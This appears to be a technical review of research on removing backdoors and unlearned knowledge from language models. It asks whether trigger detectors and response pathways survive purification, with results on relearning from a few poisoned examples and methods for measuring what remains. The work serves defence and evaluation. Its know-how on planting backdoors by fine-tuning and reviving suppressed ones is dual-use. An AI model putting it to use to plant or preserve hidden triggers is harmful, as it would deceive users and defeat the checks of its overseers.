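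Output-level training can act before the late layers of a network. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied a 24-layer GPT-2 model before and after preference training, which raises the probability of the preferred text in each pair and lowers that of the other. The training reduced a toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208, but the value vectors they had found to promote toxic words hardly changed. Small changes across many earlier MLPs shifted the residual stream so that it no longer activated those vectors.

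When they multiplied the weights that activate seven of the toxic vectors by ten, toxicity rose to 0.458, so the vectors still work. The close match with the original score partly depends on the choice of multiplier, though, since the same change would presumably make the original model more toxic too. In backdoor terms, this training left a response pathway in place but cut off the signal that activates it. Output-level training therefore does not always spare the detector and break the response.

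Other unlearning does seem to act in the later layers. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared activations for the same inputs before and after unlearning in five languages. The activations stayed very similar through the first two-thirds of the layers, slightly less so for Chinese, and then diverged sharply. This is consistent with intact early processing but doesn't prove it, because small shifts were enough to turn off GPT-2's toxic vectors.

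### Patching against a model that never saw the data

Activation patching can test whether the early activations still contain usable knowledge. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, use a full model trained on all the data, a retain model trained without the forget set, and the unlearned model. They run the full model on a question and its answer, replace its activations at one layer with another model's activations for the same text, and measure how far the log probability of the answer falls. Call the fall Δʳ when the activations come from the retain model and Δᵘ when they come from the unlearned one. Their Unlearning Depth Score is

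$$\text{UDS} = \frac{\sum_\ell \Delta^r_\ell \cdot \text{clip}\big(\Delta^u_\ell/\Delta^r_\ell,\,0,\,1\big)}{\sum_\ell \Delta^r_\ell}$$

where clip limits the ratio to between 0 and 1, and the sums cover only layers where Δʳ exceeds 0.05. The score is 0 if the full model can read the answer from the unlearned model's activations as well as from its own. It is 1 if those activations are no more use than ones from a model that never saw the answer.

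The score was tested on Llama 3.2 1B models, using questions about invented authors. It separated 30 models trained on the facts about these authors from 30 that were not, with an AUROC of 97.1% and a best cut-off of 0.77. The table gives one strong configuration of each unlearning method, chosen without using the score.

| Method | What training does | Depth score |
|---|---|---|
| UNDIAL | Matches the model's own outputs, adjusted away from the forgotten answers | 0.871 |
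| AltPO | Favours plausible alternative answers | 0.816 |
| SimNPO | Disfavours the forgotten answers, adjusting for length | 0.739 |
| IdkDPO | Favours "I don't know" over the forgotten answer | 0.686 |
| RMU | Pushes hidden activations towards a random vector | 0.667 |
| NPO | Disfavours the forgotten answers | 0.619 |
| GradDiff | Raises errors on the forget set and lowers them on the retain set | 0.515 |
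| IdkNLL | Trains the model to answer "I don't know" | 0.251 |

Only two of the eight methods pass the cut-off. Both apply their loss to the model's outputs, while RMU, which acts on hidden activations, ranks in the middle. So a loss on outputs can have effects well inside the network, and using activations instead doesn't guarantee deeper removal. These results come from one configuration per method on a small model, and different settings changed NPO's score by 0.2.

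The logit lens can overstate how much unlearning erases. In one example, a model trained with IdkDPO appeared to have forgotten that an author wrote historical fiction. The erasure score was 0.801 when based on the lens but only 0.209 when based on patching. At layer 13, patching in retain activations lowered the log probability of the answer by 1.299, while patching in unlearned activations lowered it by only 0.299. Training had changed the form of the information enough that the lens mostly missed it, but the full model's later layers could still use it.

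Depth also varied within a model. In one trained to say "I don't know", yes-or-no questions scored 0.624, while every other type, such as names and book titles, scored below 0.05. A single average for a purified model could similarly hide large differences between triggers.

The same score would work for a backdoor, with a never-poisoned model as the retain model. Unlike the detector test, this would involve running the backdoored model on a triggered prompt and measuring how much the planted response weakens.

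### Retraining on part of the forgotten facts

A patching score still depends on the activations that researchers choose to copy. Retraining tests the weights as a whole, but training a model on a forgotten fact teaches the fact again, so its return proves little. Deeb and Roger avoid this by retraining on some forgotten facts and testing on others. They choose facts that nobody could infer from one another, unlearn all of them, retrain on four-fifths (T), and measure accuracy on the remaining fifth (V). If V comes back, the model must have kept it. Their measure is

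$$\text{Recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining}}$$

They applied this mainly to Llama 3 8B, with 157 multiple-choice questions in each fifth. When gradient ascent, RMU and training on wrong answers largely preserved other knowledge, the recovery rate for facts from pretraining, such as the years of historical events, was at least 88%. Most of the knowledge was still in the weights but had become harder to elicit.

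Unlearning gave different results for facts learned through fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger trained a model on randomly generated birthdays and then unlearned them. After retraining, the recovery rate was still high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% after the same retraining, so those two methods had removed nearly everything. Attackers often plant backdoors by fine-tuning, which is a reason to expect some removal methods to work better on backdoors than unlearning does on pretrained facts.

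But the outcome depends on which layers training can change. In another test, Deeb and Roger taught a model the birthdays with the second half of its layers frozen, then froze the first half and unlearned some of the birthdays. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, while accuracy on the birthdays to be kept was 82%. Retraining on some of the unlearned birthdays brought accuracy on the rest of them back to 83%. This test is similar to a backdoor removal that edits only late layers, and it shows that a model can fail an output test while its unchanged early layers still contain what it learned.

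A low recovery rate is weaker evidence that facts were removed than a high rate is that they remain. If each fact were hidden by a separate mechanism, retraining on T would restore only the facts in T, and the recovery rate would be low even though the model still contained the facts in V.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation for why retraining works so well. They applied principal component analysis to Llama 3.1 8B's MLP activations on the forget set. Unlearning mostly changed the few components with the most variance, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of those changes. Changes along minor components were smaller and lasted better. Under a linear approximation, they derive that

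$$\text{recovery along component } k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T_r}$$

where σ_k² is the variance along the component, T_r the number of retraining steps and c a constant. If retraining reverses 90% of the change along one component, the formula predicts that it will reverse only about 2% along a component with a hundredth of the variance.

MCU removes the dominant components before computing the unlearning loss, so that training acts on the minor ones. The base method pushes MLP outputs away from their original directions. CIR, an earlier technique, removes dominant components from each weight update. The table shows accuracy on forgotten multiple-choice questions before and after partial retraining.

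| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology | Years of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| Base method | 27.3% → 55.8% | 29.9% → 58.8% | 27.0% → 51.5% |
| Base + MCU | 26.0% → 52.0% | 29.1% → 57.5% | 29.0% → 49.5% |
| Base + CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 22.1% → 29.7% | 32.7% → 39.4% |
| Base + CIR + MCU | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% | 25.9% → 30.9% |

MCU alone helps only a little, and most of the improvement comes from CIR. The best combination stays near 25%, which is chance for four options. When Xiao and colleagues removed random directions instead of the dominant ones, accuracy on the cybersecurity questions after retraining was 37.6%, about the same as with CIR alone. That supports their claim that the choice of directions matters, but it doesn't show that the knowledge has left the weights, because the minor components might just be slower to recover.

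*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports, from tests of six methods, that emphasising the relevant keywords in a prompt recovers much of the supposedly forgotten knowledge without retraining. Unlearning that resists this recovery tends to damage the model more widely.

### Forgetting things nobody asked to remove

One reason for the wider damage is that models store different things in overlapping directions. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call this knowledge superposition in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*. They looked for pairs of entities, such as people, brands or medical terms, whose activations nearly coincide in at least one layer after a correction for directions that all entities share. The paired entities need not be related in meaning. The researchers then had Llama and Qwen models unlearn one entity in such pairs and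 tested the models on the other.

Knowledge of the untouched targets, the entities nobody had asked to remove, fell by 0.331 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, while knowledge of unrelated entities fell by 0.082. Unlearning the same number of random entities instead lowered knowledge of the untouched targets by only 0.052. This control matches the number of entities but not how thoroughly the model forgot them, so the overlap may not explain the whole difference.

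They also trained the damaged models to recover the entities lost unintentionally while still suppressing the target entities, which the models were meant to forget. In one Llama test, the score for the unintentionally lost entities fell from 0.84 to 0.50, then recovered to 0.80. The score for the target entities fell from 0.83 to 0.38, then rose to 0.59 despite a loss term designed to keep it down. Some of that rise may be general repair, because unrelated entities also recovered, from 0.59 to 0.69. The rest suggests that the model had kept some knowledge of the target entities.

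In work on backdoors, Bouger and colleagues found that training a model to ignore one trigger can suppress another. Such overlap is useful if the model loses another backdoor but harmful if it loses ordinary knowledge. Erasing every trace of a trigger made of real words could damage the model's handling of those words and of others whose representations share the same directions. More selective edits may reduce this damage. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) reports that editing individual features within the weights removes concepts more precisely and reliably.

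### Facts compared with trigger detectors

Backdoor removal and unlearning often use the same kind of training, which targets only the model's outputs and can leave earlier processing intact. Unlearning has failed if the birthday a model was meant to forget is still in its weights, but a model that still distinguishes prompts containing the trigger "cf" after backdoor removal may only be using an ordinary ability to recognise words.

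Deeb and Roger's definition of removal helps to separate the two. Take a question whose answer nobody could guess, such as whether an organisation was founded in 1948 or 1949, and let Y be the answer in the training data. An unlearning method U has removed the fact from weights θ only if

$$I\big(U(\theta);\, Y\big) = 0$$

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The weights after unlearning must give no clue to which answer the model originally learned.

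For a backdoor, Y could be the trigger itself. Suppose an attacker picks the trigger at random from 1,000 equally unusual phrases. An ordinary ability to recognise phrases covers all 1,000, so it can't be used to identify the attacker's choice, but a detector that poisoned training has sharpened for one phrase can. By this standard, a model could lose every trace of the attack and still detect its old trigger, so probes of purified models need control phrases.

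The planted behaviour may be an ordinary ability too, such as writing French or refusing a request. Li and Kim argue that the attacker adds the link between the trigger and the behaviour. This link is the closest counterpart to a fact. Partial retraining could test whether it survives removal. Researchers would plant many backdoors with randomly paired triggers and responses, remove them all, and retrain the model on some of the pairs. If the other triggers started to produce their own responses again, the purified model must have kept those links. Giving a never-poisoned model the same retraining would show how often the right response appears by chance.

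Some reference models are also easier to obtain than others. Researchers can train a model without a set of invented authors, but to get one without a fact from pretraining, they would have to repeat the pretraining. They can avoid this by choosing facts that nobody could guess, because chance then serves as the reference. For backdoors, a never-poisoned model is fairly easy to make when the attacker fine-tuned a public model. No fixed chance level can replace it, because how well an unpoisoned model separates a trigger from similar phrases depends on the phrase, the layer and the model.

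Lee, Kim and Jo found that they could rank unlearning methods without the retain model. Ranking 150 models by Δᵘ alone gave almost the same order as the full score (rank correlation 0.994). A defender without a never-poisoned model might likewise rank purified models by how little of the trigger's signal the backdoored model can still use. The ranking would not show whether the top-ranked model had lost the detector, or whether the lowest-ranked one had kept anything beyond ordinary word recognition.

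## Do surviving trigger features predict relearning?

When a purified model regains its backdoor after a little retraining, researchers usually infer that part of the backdoor had survived. To predict relearning, they would instead measure a trigger feature in the purified model before retraining it, and use that measurement to estimate how quickly the backdoor will return.

ASR can't make this prediction, because it is near zero in every purified model. A useful measure would have to rank many purified models by relearning speed. Speed itself needs a baseline, since a never-poisoned model can learn the backdoor from scratch. Let n be the number of training steps a model needs to reach an ASR of 50% on a fixed set of poisoned examples. The head start of purified model i is then

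$$H_i = \log_2 \frac{n_{\text{never}}}{n_i}$$

A head start of 0 means the purified model learns no faster than a never-poisoned one, and 1 means it needs half as many steps. A trigger feature predicts relearning if models in which it is stronger, compared with the never-poisoned model, tend to have larger head starts. The earlier two-weight example gives some reason to doubt that trigger features do this, because the head start was the same whether the detector or the response weight had survived.

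### Five poisoned examples

*Suppression Is Not Erasure* comes closest to such a test on a language model. After reducing the attack success rate of a poisoned Qwen2.5-0.5B adapter to zero, Fu and Gao merged the purified adapter into the base model's weights, attached a fresh adapter, and trained it on five poisoned examples. They tested the model on 12 prompts after each epoch (one pass through the examples). The loss in the table is the model's error on the five examples during the first epoch.

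| Starting model | First-epoch loss | ASR after 1 epoch | ASR after 2 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purified adapter | 0.399 | 100% | 100% |
| Clean base model | 2.270 | 0% | 100% |
| Adapter trained on 1,000 clean examples | 3.020 | 0% | 41.7% |
| Poisoned adapter plus random noise | 0.057 | 100% | 100% |
| Poisoned adapter, output directions permuted | 2.255 | 0% | 100% |
| Poisoned adapter, output directions rotated | 2.369 | 0% | 100% |
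| Poisoned adapter, output matrix set to zero | 2.266 | 0% | 100% |

The purified model clearly has a head start, but the size of that head start is uncertain. Fu and Gao measured ASR only at the end of each epoch, and one epoch is at most five weight updates. The purified model reached 50% ASR somewhere in the first five updates and the clean base somewhere in the next five, so the clean base could have needed anywhere from slightly more updates than the purified model to nearly 10 times as many.

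The size of the head start also depends on which never-poisoned model is the baseline. The clean base learns the backdoor by the second epoch, but the model trained on 1,000 clean examples, as many as the poisoned adapter had, reaches an attack success rate (ASR) of only 41.7% by then. When Fu and Gao varied the amount of clean training, the second-epoch ASR was 100% with 50 examples, 66.7% with 100 and 33.3% with 5,000. The adapter trained on 1,000 clean examples is the fairer baseline because the purified adapter has had that training too, and the head start looks larger against it.

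### Removing more of the trigger's effect

Fu and Gao repeated the projection for up to six rounds to vary how much of the backdoor survived. Each round removed one more direction from both the input and output sides of every module. Before retraining, they measured how strongly their trigger suffixes still changed the adapter's output, as a percentage of the original effect.

| Rounds | Trigger's remaining effect on adapter output | Adapter norm | First-epoch loss | ASR after 1 epoch |
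|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.3% | 3.46 | 0.424 | 100% |
| 2 | 36.6% | 2.93 | 0.883 | 100% |
| 3 | 28.4% | 2.51 | 1.236 | 75% |
| 4 | 22.7% | 2.14 | 1.558 | 41.7% |
| 5 | 16.9% | 1.77 | 1.770 | 8.3% |
| 6 | 12.4% | 1.38 | 1.978 | 0% |

The rank correlation between the remaining effect and first-epoch ASR was 0.986. After the second epoch, ASR was 100% in every row and for the clean base.

The correlation is weak evidence because both quantities fall at almost every round, and any two series that do this have a rank correlation close to 1. The adapter's norm also falls, and it has exactly the same correlation with ASR. The table therefore can't show whether relearning slows because less of the trigger's effect remains or because less of the adapter remains.

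Fu and Gao used the noise, permutation and rotation controls in the first table to separate these explanations. Adding noise raised the poisoned adapter's norm from 4.38 to 10.09, matching the clean adapter's, and the model still reached 100% in one epoch. Permuting or rotating the output directions removed the head start, even though the norm stayed at 4.38, above the purified adapter's 3.46. So the norm alone doesn't determine relearning speed. The noise control is the weaker of the two because it starts from the poisoned adapter, not a purified one. A first-epoch loss of 0.057 suggests that the model could already produce the planted response before retraining.

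The rotation control bears more directly on trigger detectors. Rotating a module's output changes the direction in which the trigger moves it, but not how far. If the module's input stayed the same, a linear probe fitted to the rotated output would separate triggered from untriggered prompts exactly as well as before. Yet the rotated model learned the backdoor no faster than the clean base. This suggests that a detectable trigger is not enough to give a head start, which also depends on where the adapter writes its signal. The inference is uncertain because rotating every module also changes what later modules receive, and Fu and Gao fitted no probes.

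Their measure also mixes detection and response. It is the trigger's effect on the adapter's output, which shrinks if either the input matrix A stops detecting the trigger or the output matrix B stops passing that signal on. The projection is designed to reduce this same effect.

The zeroed adapter in the first table learned the backdoor no faster than the clean base, but this result doesn't show whether a surviving detector speeds relearning. Fu and Gao kept A and set B to zero, then merged the adapter. Merging adds only the product BA to the base weights, and that product is zero, so A disappears along with B. A direct test would leave the adapter unmerged and keep training the original A and B. Fu and Gao took a first step toward this by calculating the initial gradient for an unmerged adapter with one direction removed from B. On average, 3.5% of the gradient's energy pointed along the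 removed direction, about 31 times what a random direction would receive. Because A still responds to the trigger, training immediately starts to restore the removed direction. They did not report how fast an unmerged adapter relearns compared with one whose A had never been poisoned.

Some of the published figures also conflict. In the six-round experiment, one round of projection on both sides gives a first-epoch ASR of 100%, measured on 12 prompts with one random seed. A separate run gives 48.7%, averaged over 50 unseen prompts and three seeds. The different prompts can't fully explain the gap, because the first-epoch losses don't depend on the test prompts and are also far apart, at 0.424 and 1.719. The adapter norms differ too, at 3.46 and 2.84. The 3.46 matches an adapter projected on the output side only, so the two runs probably did not start from the same purified model.

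The dose-response result therefore consists of six points from one method on a model with half a billion parameters. Each ASR was measured on 12 prompts, so it can change only in steps of 8.3 percentage points. A few other results fit the pattern. Five rounds on the output side alone left 18.0% of the trigger's effect and a first-epoch ASR of 16.7%, and removing six directions at once left 16.5% of the effect and an ASR of 0%.

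The pattern may not carry over to other models. Removing six directions from a 1.8-billion-parameter InternLM model raised the first-epoch loss from 0.16 to 1.63, but ASR still reached 100% in one epoch. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the same edit produced a similar loss of 1.83 but an ASR of 0%. Fu and Gao attribute the difference to InternLM's combined attention matrix, which gives the adapter less room to keep its functions separate. Whatever the cause, a threshold estimated on one model could be badly wrong for another.

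### The same test on image models

Experiments on image classifiers provide more evidence about relearning, though not about trigger detectors. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin et al., 2024) planted four backdoors in classifiers, purified them with several methods, and then fine-tuned each purified classifier for five epochs on 1,000 images, of which one to ten were poisoned, depending on the backdoor. The table shows ASR before and after this retraining for two of the backdoors, a patch (five poisoned images) and a blended pattern (one poisoned image).

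| Model | Small patch | Blended pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Never-poisoned | 0.6% → 0.2% | 0.9% → 8.1% |
| Trained on the real trigger with correct labels | 0.9% → 1.1% | 3.4% → 4.9% |
| ANP (pruning) | 4.2% → 100% | 0.3% → 54.9% |
| I-BAU (fine-tuning) | 1.6% → 100% | 5.8% → 100% |
| FT-SAM (fine-tuning) | 2.1% → 100% | 2.0% → 78.9% |
| FST (fine-tuning) | 0.8% → 100% | 0.8% → 99.9% |
| BTI (training on a reconstructed trigger) | 1.1% → 100% | 0.0% → 99.8% |
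| PAM | 1.1% → 3.9% | 1.7% → 2.7% |

Comparison with the never-poisoned row makes this stronger evidence of a head start than a high ASR after retraining alone. The row also shows that the test is useful only in a narrow range, since ten patched images were enough to raise a clean model's ASR considerably. Min and colleagues therefore kept the number of poisoned images very small. They conclude that backdoor features survive in the purified models. ASR before retraining did not predict this. BTI, for example, started with the lowest ASR on the blended pattern and reached almost 100% after retraining.

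Training on the real trigger with correct labels made the classifiers almost as resistant to relearning the backdoor as a never-poisoned one. In the two-weight example, the same kind of training left one weight intact and relearning was fast. The classifiers may differ because they learned to give the right answer confidently when the trigger was present, which retraining first had to undo. If so, slow relearning is poor evidence that the detector is gone, because a model could still detect the trigger but strongly favour the correct answer.

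Min and colleagues also describe a quantity that researchers can calculate before retraining. They mix the weights of the backdoored model W₀ and the purified model W₁,

$$W(t) = (1-t)\,W_0 + t\,W_1$$

and measure ASR as t goes from 1, the purified model, to 0, the backdoored one. For the ordinary defences, ASR had risen above 20% by the time the backdoored model supplied a little over half of the weights. For models trained on the real trigger, it stayed at about 2% or less until the backdoored model supplied more than 80%.

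Min and colleagues' own defence, PAM, uses this difference. It calculates each training update from a model slightly closer to the backdoored one, which moves the purified model further away along the path. Larger steps made models more resistant to relearning but slightly less accurate on clean images. The path is therefore a promising predictor of relearning, though they report no correlation across individual models. It also depends on the weights as a whole, so it can't show whether a detector or a response pathway is responsible.

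These backdoors can be brought back without retraining the classifier or otherwise changing its weights. The researchers trained a small network to add faint changes to triggered images, imitating what retraining does to the purified classifier. This raised the attack success rate by 66 percentage points on average. It had little effect on never-poisoned classifiers, partly because the training penalised changes that fooled a classifier with the backdoor properly removed.

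For models that handle both images and text, *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* reports relearning curves after re-poisoning with 10 to 500 examples. The paper's method, OrthoPurify, finds the directions in the poisoned weight change that lie more than 50° from those of a model briefly fine-tuned on clean data, and removes them. The share of the backdoor's energy that survives a defence is

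$$r = \frac{\sum_\ell \|\Delta W'_\ell D_\ell\|_F^2}{\sum_\ell \|\Delta W_\ell D_\ell\|_F^2}$$

where ΔW and ΔW' are the fine-tuning changes to layer ℓ before and after the defence, and D holds the suspicious directions. The ratio was at least 0.93 for four other defences and at most 0.17 for OrthoPurify. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, models treated with two of those defences regained a high ASR with as few as 50 poisoned examples, while OrthoPurify's rose much more slowly.

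The models are ordered as they would be if r predicted relearning, but few of them can be used to test this. CLP, one of the two other defences, left ASR above 50%, so its curve starts from a backdoor that still worked. That leaves only two purified models, Fine-Pruning and OrthoPurify, for each of two backdoors. The comparison also lacks a never-poisoned model, so OrthoPurify could be relearning at the speed such a model would learn, or it could still have a head start. In addition, r can't isolate a trigger detector. The attacks changed only the adapter between a frozen image encoder and a frozen language model, so any information about the trigger in the encoder's output is the same in every model, poisoned or not.

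### Internal measures that forecast recovery

Research on unlearning has tested forecasts more directly, although the models had no backdoors. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, audited 398 models that had unlearned facts about invented authors. They looked at questions the models no longer answered and used a refinement of the logit lens, which estimates how later layers would transform an activation, to check whether the answer was among the ten most strongly supported words in the middle layers. Let A be the share of questions for which it was. Their score is

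$$\frac{A_{\text{unlearned}} - A_{\text{never}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{never}}}$$

so a model that never saw the authors scores 0 and the original model scores 1. They then retrained a sample of the unlearned models on some of the authors and tested them on the others, and did the same to the model that had never seen any of them.

The score predicted how many steps a model needed to recover (rank correlation −0.70) and, less well, how much the model recovered beyond the never-exposed model (0.35). It could not predict which individual facts would return. When Song and colleagues trained models to lower the score directly, the score fell but the models recovered more after retraining.

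Different internal measures can also rank the same methods differently. Song and colleagues found that UNDIAL left a great deal accessible (median score 0.88) and NPO almost nothing (0.00), whereas Lee, Kim and Jo's patching score had ranked UNDIAL first and NPO sixth. The choice of configurations may explain part of the disagreement, but one measure's success at forecasting one kind of recovery is weak evidence of how well another measure would do.

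Other methods forecast relearning from the model's weights. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, use squared gradients to measure how sensitive the weights are to particular text. Across 11 unlearned models, this measure correlated with recovery after relearning (rank correlation 0.65, p = 0.030). They also warn that a model damaged by unlearning can look resistant to relearning. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that the distance between the original and unlearned weights is a poor guide unless the changes are concentrated in the weights that matter for the forgotten material.

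None of these is a probe for the trigger, and no published study appears to have compared trigger-probe accuracy with relearning speed in purified language models. The nearest evidence from backdoors comes from image classifiers, where Zhu, Wei and colleagues found that similarity to the backdoored model's activations did not distinguish a defence that brief retraining undid from one that withstood it.

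### An experiment that could settle it

If the true correlation were 0.35, as it was for the amount recovered in Song and colleagues' study, researchers would need about 60 independent purified models for an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level. At 0.70 they would need about 14. Models purified from the same backdoored model aren't independent, so the set should cover several backdoors, removal methods and random seeds. It should include models that score poorly on ordinary tasks only if the analysis accounts for the damage.

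Researchers would pair each backdoored model with a never-poisoned one trained on the same clean data, and apply the same removal method to both. Before any retraining, they would fit trigger probes on both models, using harmless phrases as controls, and take the difference in accuracy. Probe accuracy alone can overstate what survived removal. In one case in *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), an image classifier scored 0% on classes it had unlearned, while a probe still recovered them 75% of the time. But a probe on a classifier retrained without those classes reached about 46%. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) fits probes only on examples the model was allowed to keep, then tests them on the deleted ones. Researchers could adapt this to backdoors by planting several triggers for the same response, removing one, fitting the probe on the others, and testing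 it on the removed one.

The retraining should separate the detector from the response pathway, which the usual test can't do. The simplest way is to change what the model has to relearn:

| Retraining examples | What could give a head start |
|---|---|
| Old trigger, old response | Either half of the backdoor |
| Old trigger, new response | A surviving trigger detector |
| New trigger, old response | A surviving response pathway |
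| New trigger, new response | Neither, so this measures general ease of learning |

In the two-weight example, a model that kept the detector would quickly learn a new response to the old trigger, while a model that kept only the response weight would have no head start. If probe accuracy predicts the head start in the second row but not in the first, the detector survives and is usable, but it doesn't limit how fast the original backdoor returns.

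The retraining text must be the same for every model, because *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that unlearned models recover much faster from text whose sentence structure resembles that of the forgotten text. Attack success rate (ASR) should be measured after every update, on at least a few hundred prompts. The analysis should then check whether the probe adds anything to simpler predictors, such as the distance between the weights and the trigger's remaining effect on the logits. It should also fit the forecast on some removal methods and test it on others, since the probe might otherwise only identify which method was used.

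Even if a surviving trigger detector predicts faster relearning, that wouldn't show that it causes it. *Lost but not erased* (2026) describes a way to test for causation. It studied speech models that had learned a language, lost it during training on another, and then relearned it faster than control models. The researchers swapped groups of layers between these models and ones without the early exposure, then compared how many steps each needed to reach 70% accuracy. Swapping the earliest layers shrank the advantage most. With backdoors, researchers could replace a purified model's early layers with those of its never-poisoned counterpart and retrain it. If the advantage disappeared, the early layers would be responsible for it. Erasing only the probe's direction from the purified model's original early layers would then show whether the trigger signal was the reason.

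The experiment would take little compute at the scale of Fu and Gao's study. They trained an adapter on 1,000 clean examples in about nine minutes, so training 60 such adapters would take about nine hours.

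## Does a surviving trigger detector count as an unremoved backdoor?

Suppose a removal method brings a model's attack success rate (ASR) to zero, and well-controlled tests then show that its trigger detector is intact. One researcher could report that the method removed the backdoor and another that it only disconnected it, even if they agreed on every measurement. They would disagree about what the word "backdoor" covers. There are at least four answers:

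- Behavioural: a backdoor is a link between a trigger and a behaviour, so a detector linked to nothing is not one.
- Structural: a backdoor is the mechanism that poisoned training built, and a dormant mechanism is still there.
- Comparative: only what a never-poisoned model lacks counts as a backdoor.
- Dispositional: what matters is how easily the triggered behaviour returns.

These names are not standard. Most papers adopt one of the answers through their choice of measurement, without arguing for it.

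### A link between trigger and behaviour

Li and Kim give a clear behavioural definition. They call the trigger a key k, which the attacker inserts anywhere in a prompt x, and let Y_b be a class of malicious outputs. In a backdoored model,

$$\Pr\big[y \in Y_b \mid x \oplus k\big] \gg \Pr\big[y \in Y_b \mid x\big]$$

where x ⊕ k is the prompt with the key inserted. Purification succeeds if it breaks this association for an unknown key in any position and keeps the model's ordinary abilities. If a purified model registers the key but answers as usual, the two probabilities are about equal and the backdoor is gone.

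This definition fits the fact that a backdoor does its harm through outputs. It also doesn't count a model as backdoored just for recognising unusual phrases, which Li and Kim think even a clean attention module can do. A tester can apply the definition without access to the weights.

Some theoretical work on backdoors takes a similar approach. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) defines a backdoor as two algorithms, one that trains a classifier and returns a secret key, and one that uses the key to alter an input so that the classifier's answer changes. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) defines a mitigator as an algorithm that can query the suspicious model and draw fresh labelled examples but cannot access the model's weights. A global mitigator produces a new function to replace the model, while a local one returns an answer for a single input and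 leaves the backdoored model unchanged.

Papers on language models often apply the same standard. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Its evidence for "backdoor removal" is that mean ASR fell from 0.95 to 0.01 while mean utility barely changed, from 3.57 to 3.56.

The behavioural definition is hard to apply because a model that was never poisoned can satisfy Li and Kim's inequality. This can happen when the trigger itself makes refusals more likely, as the grammatical pattern may have done in Kim and Lee's clean Llama 2.

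The answer also depends on which system the tester examines. *LoRA-Patch* (2026) suppresses backdoors in downloaded adapters by adjusting activations while the model runs, without changing the weights of the adapter or the base model. By this definition, the protected system has no backdoor if its ASR is low, but the full backdoor returns when anyone runs the same adapter without the protection.

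### A mechanism that has stopped working

The structural answer comes mainly from research on image classifiers. Zhu and colleagues argued in 2024 that after a defence "the backdoors just lie dormant rather than being eliminated". They relied partly on their backdoor existence coefficient, which compares a defended model's activations with the backdoored model's. In experiments with nine attacks and eight defences, they also found that slightly altered versions of the original trigger could bring back the attacker's intended output.

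If a small change to the trigger restores the behaviour, a low attack success rate on the exact trigger is poor evidence of safety. This is a good reason to count a complete but inactive pathway from trigger to behaviour as a backdoor. It is a much weaker reason to count a detector alone, because if the detector is no longer connected to the behaviour, changing the trigger won't restore it.

*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* extends the argument to inputs that look nothing like the original trigger. The researchers planted four kinds of backdoor in image classifiers, applied several defences, and then looked for other small image changes that shift the classifier's features in the same direction as the original trigger. The table gives ASR after two of the defences on a ten-class dataset, where chance is about 10%.

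| Original trigger | BAN: original trigger | BAN: other inputs | NAD: original trigger | NAD: other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White patch | 12% | 81% | 9% | 63% |
| Blended image | 9% | 87% | 8% | 79% |
| Slight warping | 9% | 82% | 10% | 68% |
| Pattern that varies with the image | 21% | 74% | 10% | 85% |

They also trained classifiers on triggered images with the correct labels. This reduced the original trigger's success rate to near chance, except for the pattern that varies with the image, but other inputs often still produced the attacker's class.

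According to the paper, the defences stop the original trigger from shifting the features, but the classifier's last layer still associates a shift in that direction with the attacker's class. If so, the trigger detector is broken and the response pathway survives, which is the opposite of a surviving detector with a cut response. The study therefore supports the structural answer for response pathways but has little bearing on detectors.

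Even that support is uncertain, because the researchers tested never-poisoned classifiers only with the original triggers, not the other inputs. When Min and colleagues searched for small changes that would reactivate a purified classifier, the first version of their search found changes that also fooled a clean one. Some of the high rates in the table may therefore reflect a general weakness of image classifiers. That would also help explain why training on the new inputs with correct labels achieved so little. After that training, newly found inputs still worked more than 95% of the time for three of the four backdoors on the ten-class dataset.

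### What a never-poisoned model lacks

One way to answer is to compare the detector with what an unpoisoned model has, because nothing inside a model marks a feature as planted. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) shows that without information about the structure of the training data, nobody can distinguish a backdoor attack from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. That result is about finding poisoned training examples, but the same problem arises inside a trained model. A detector for a rare phrase looks like any other phrase detector until researchers make the comparison.

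Other definitions already include such a comparison. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors* defines undetectability relative to a target training algorithm, the honest procedure that the attacker imitates. Zhu and colleagues use a coefficient that is 0 for the clean model, so even their structural claim depends on a comparison with a model that was never poisoned.

The comparison is between the models themselves, not their training histories. Antoun and colleagues ran early tests on Apertus, a family of models whose pretraining data included 50 poisoned conversations, repeated twice, that pair a trigger with a German response. The released models did not respond reliably to the trigger, probably because there were so few examples. If their internals also match those of an unpoisoned model, there is nothing to remove, even though their training data was poisoned.

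But a difference from the reference is not necessarily harmful. Removal training can teach a model something new about the trigger, and the comparison alone does not show whether that makes the model safer or more dangerous.

### How easily the behaviour returns

Min and colleagues call a purified model's safety superficial if brief retraining undoes it. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* gives an example from a language-model adapter whose planted response is a phishing message in Chinese. After one epoch of training on five poisoned examples, the attack success rate was 100% for the purified model and 25% for the clean base model.

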